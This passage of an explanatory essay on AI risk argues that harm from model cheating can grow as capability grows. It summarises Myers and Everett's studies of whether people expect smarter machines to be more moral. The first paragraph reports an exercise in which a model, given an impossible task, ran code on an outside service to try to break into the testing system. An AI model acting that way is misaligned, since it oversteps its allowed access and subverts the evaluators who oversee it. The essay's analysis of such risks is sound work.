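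Harm could rise even as cheating becomes less frequent. Suppose one model cheats in 4 percent of runs and its successor in 1 percent, but the successor's abilities make each incident ten times as damaging. If each incident with the first model does one unit of harm, the expected harm per 100 runs rises from 4 units to 10. In one of the institute's exercises, a faulty set-up made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the testing system. A weaker model with the same inclination might not have got that far.

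### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many laypeople seem to accept something like the hopeful argument. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people. In several, participants read about an imaginary AI system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and rated how moral it or he would be. Those who read that OmegaAI or Tom was highly intelligent expected better morals than those who read that it or he was not.

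Part of that is reasonable, since it takes some intelligence to know what others consider wrong. The psychologists therefore asked separately about *moral competence*, such as knowing moral norms and foreseeing harm, and *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help and to avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. Participants still expected greater intelligence to improve both, though they expected a larger improvement in competence.

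In a study by Myers and Everett, participants rated an unintelligent machine called OmegaAI or an unintelligent man called Tom, then read that a breakthrough had made it or him superintelligent. Expected moral motivation rose about twice as much for the machine as for the man. The evidence would justify the opposite, because people have a biological basis for concern and a machine may not. But OmegaAI's ratings had more room to rise, and when Myers and Everett asked directly how much the breakthrough would change OmegaAI or Tom, the answers did not differ between the two.

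In that last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. This makes sense if they were judging its intentions and abilities separately. All the ratings were of an imaginary system, so they don't show how much people would let a real one do.

The belief that cleverer models are more trustworthy may be roughly accurate now. Myers and Everett cite research in which more capable models tend to match human moral judgments more closely, but they attribute this mainly to developers' safety training. Someone who trusts a model because it is clever will therefore be right as long as developers keep up that training, but wrong about a model whose safety training has been removed, since it can be just as clever.
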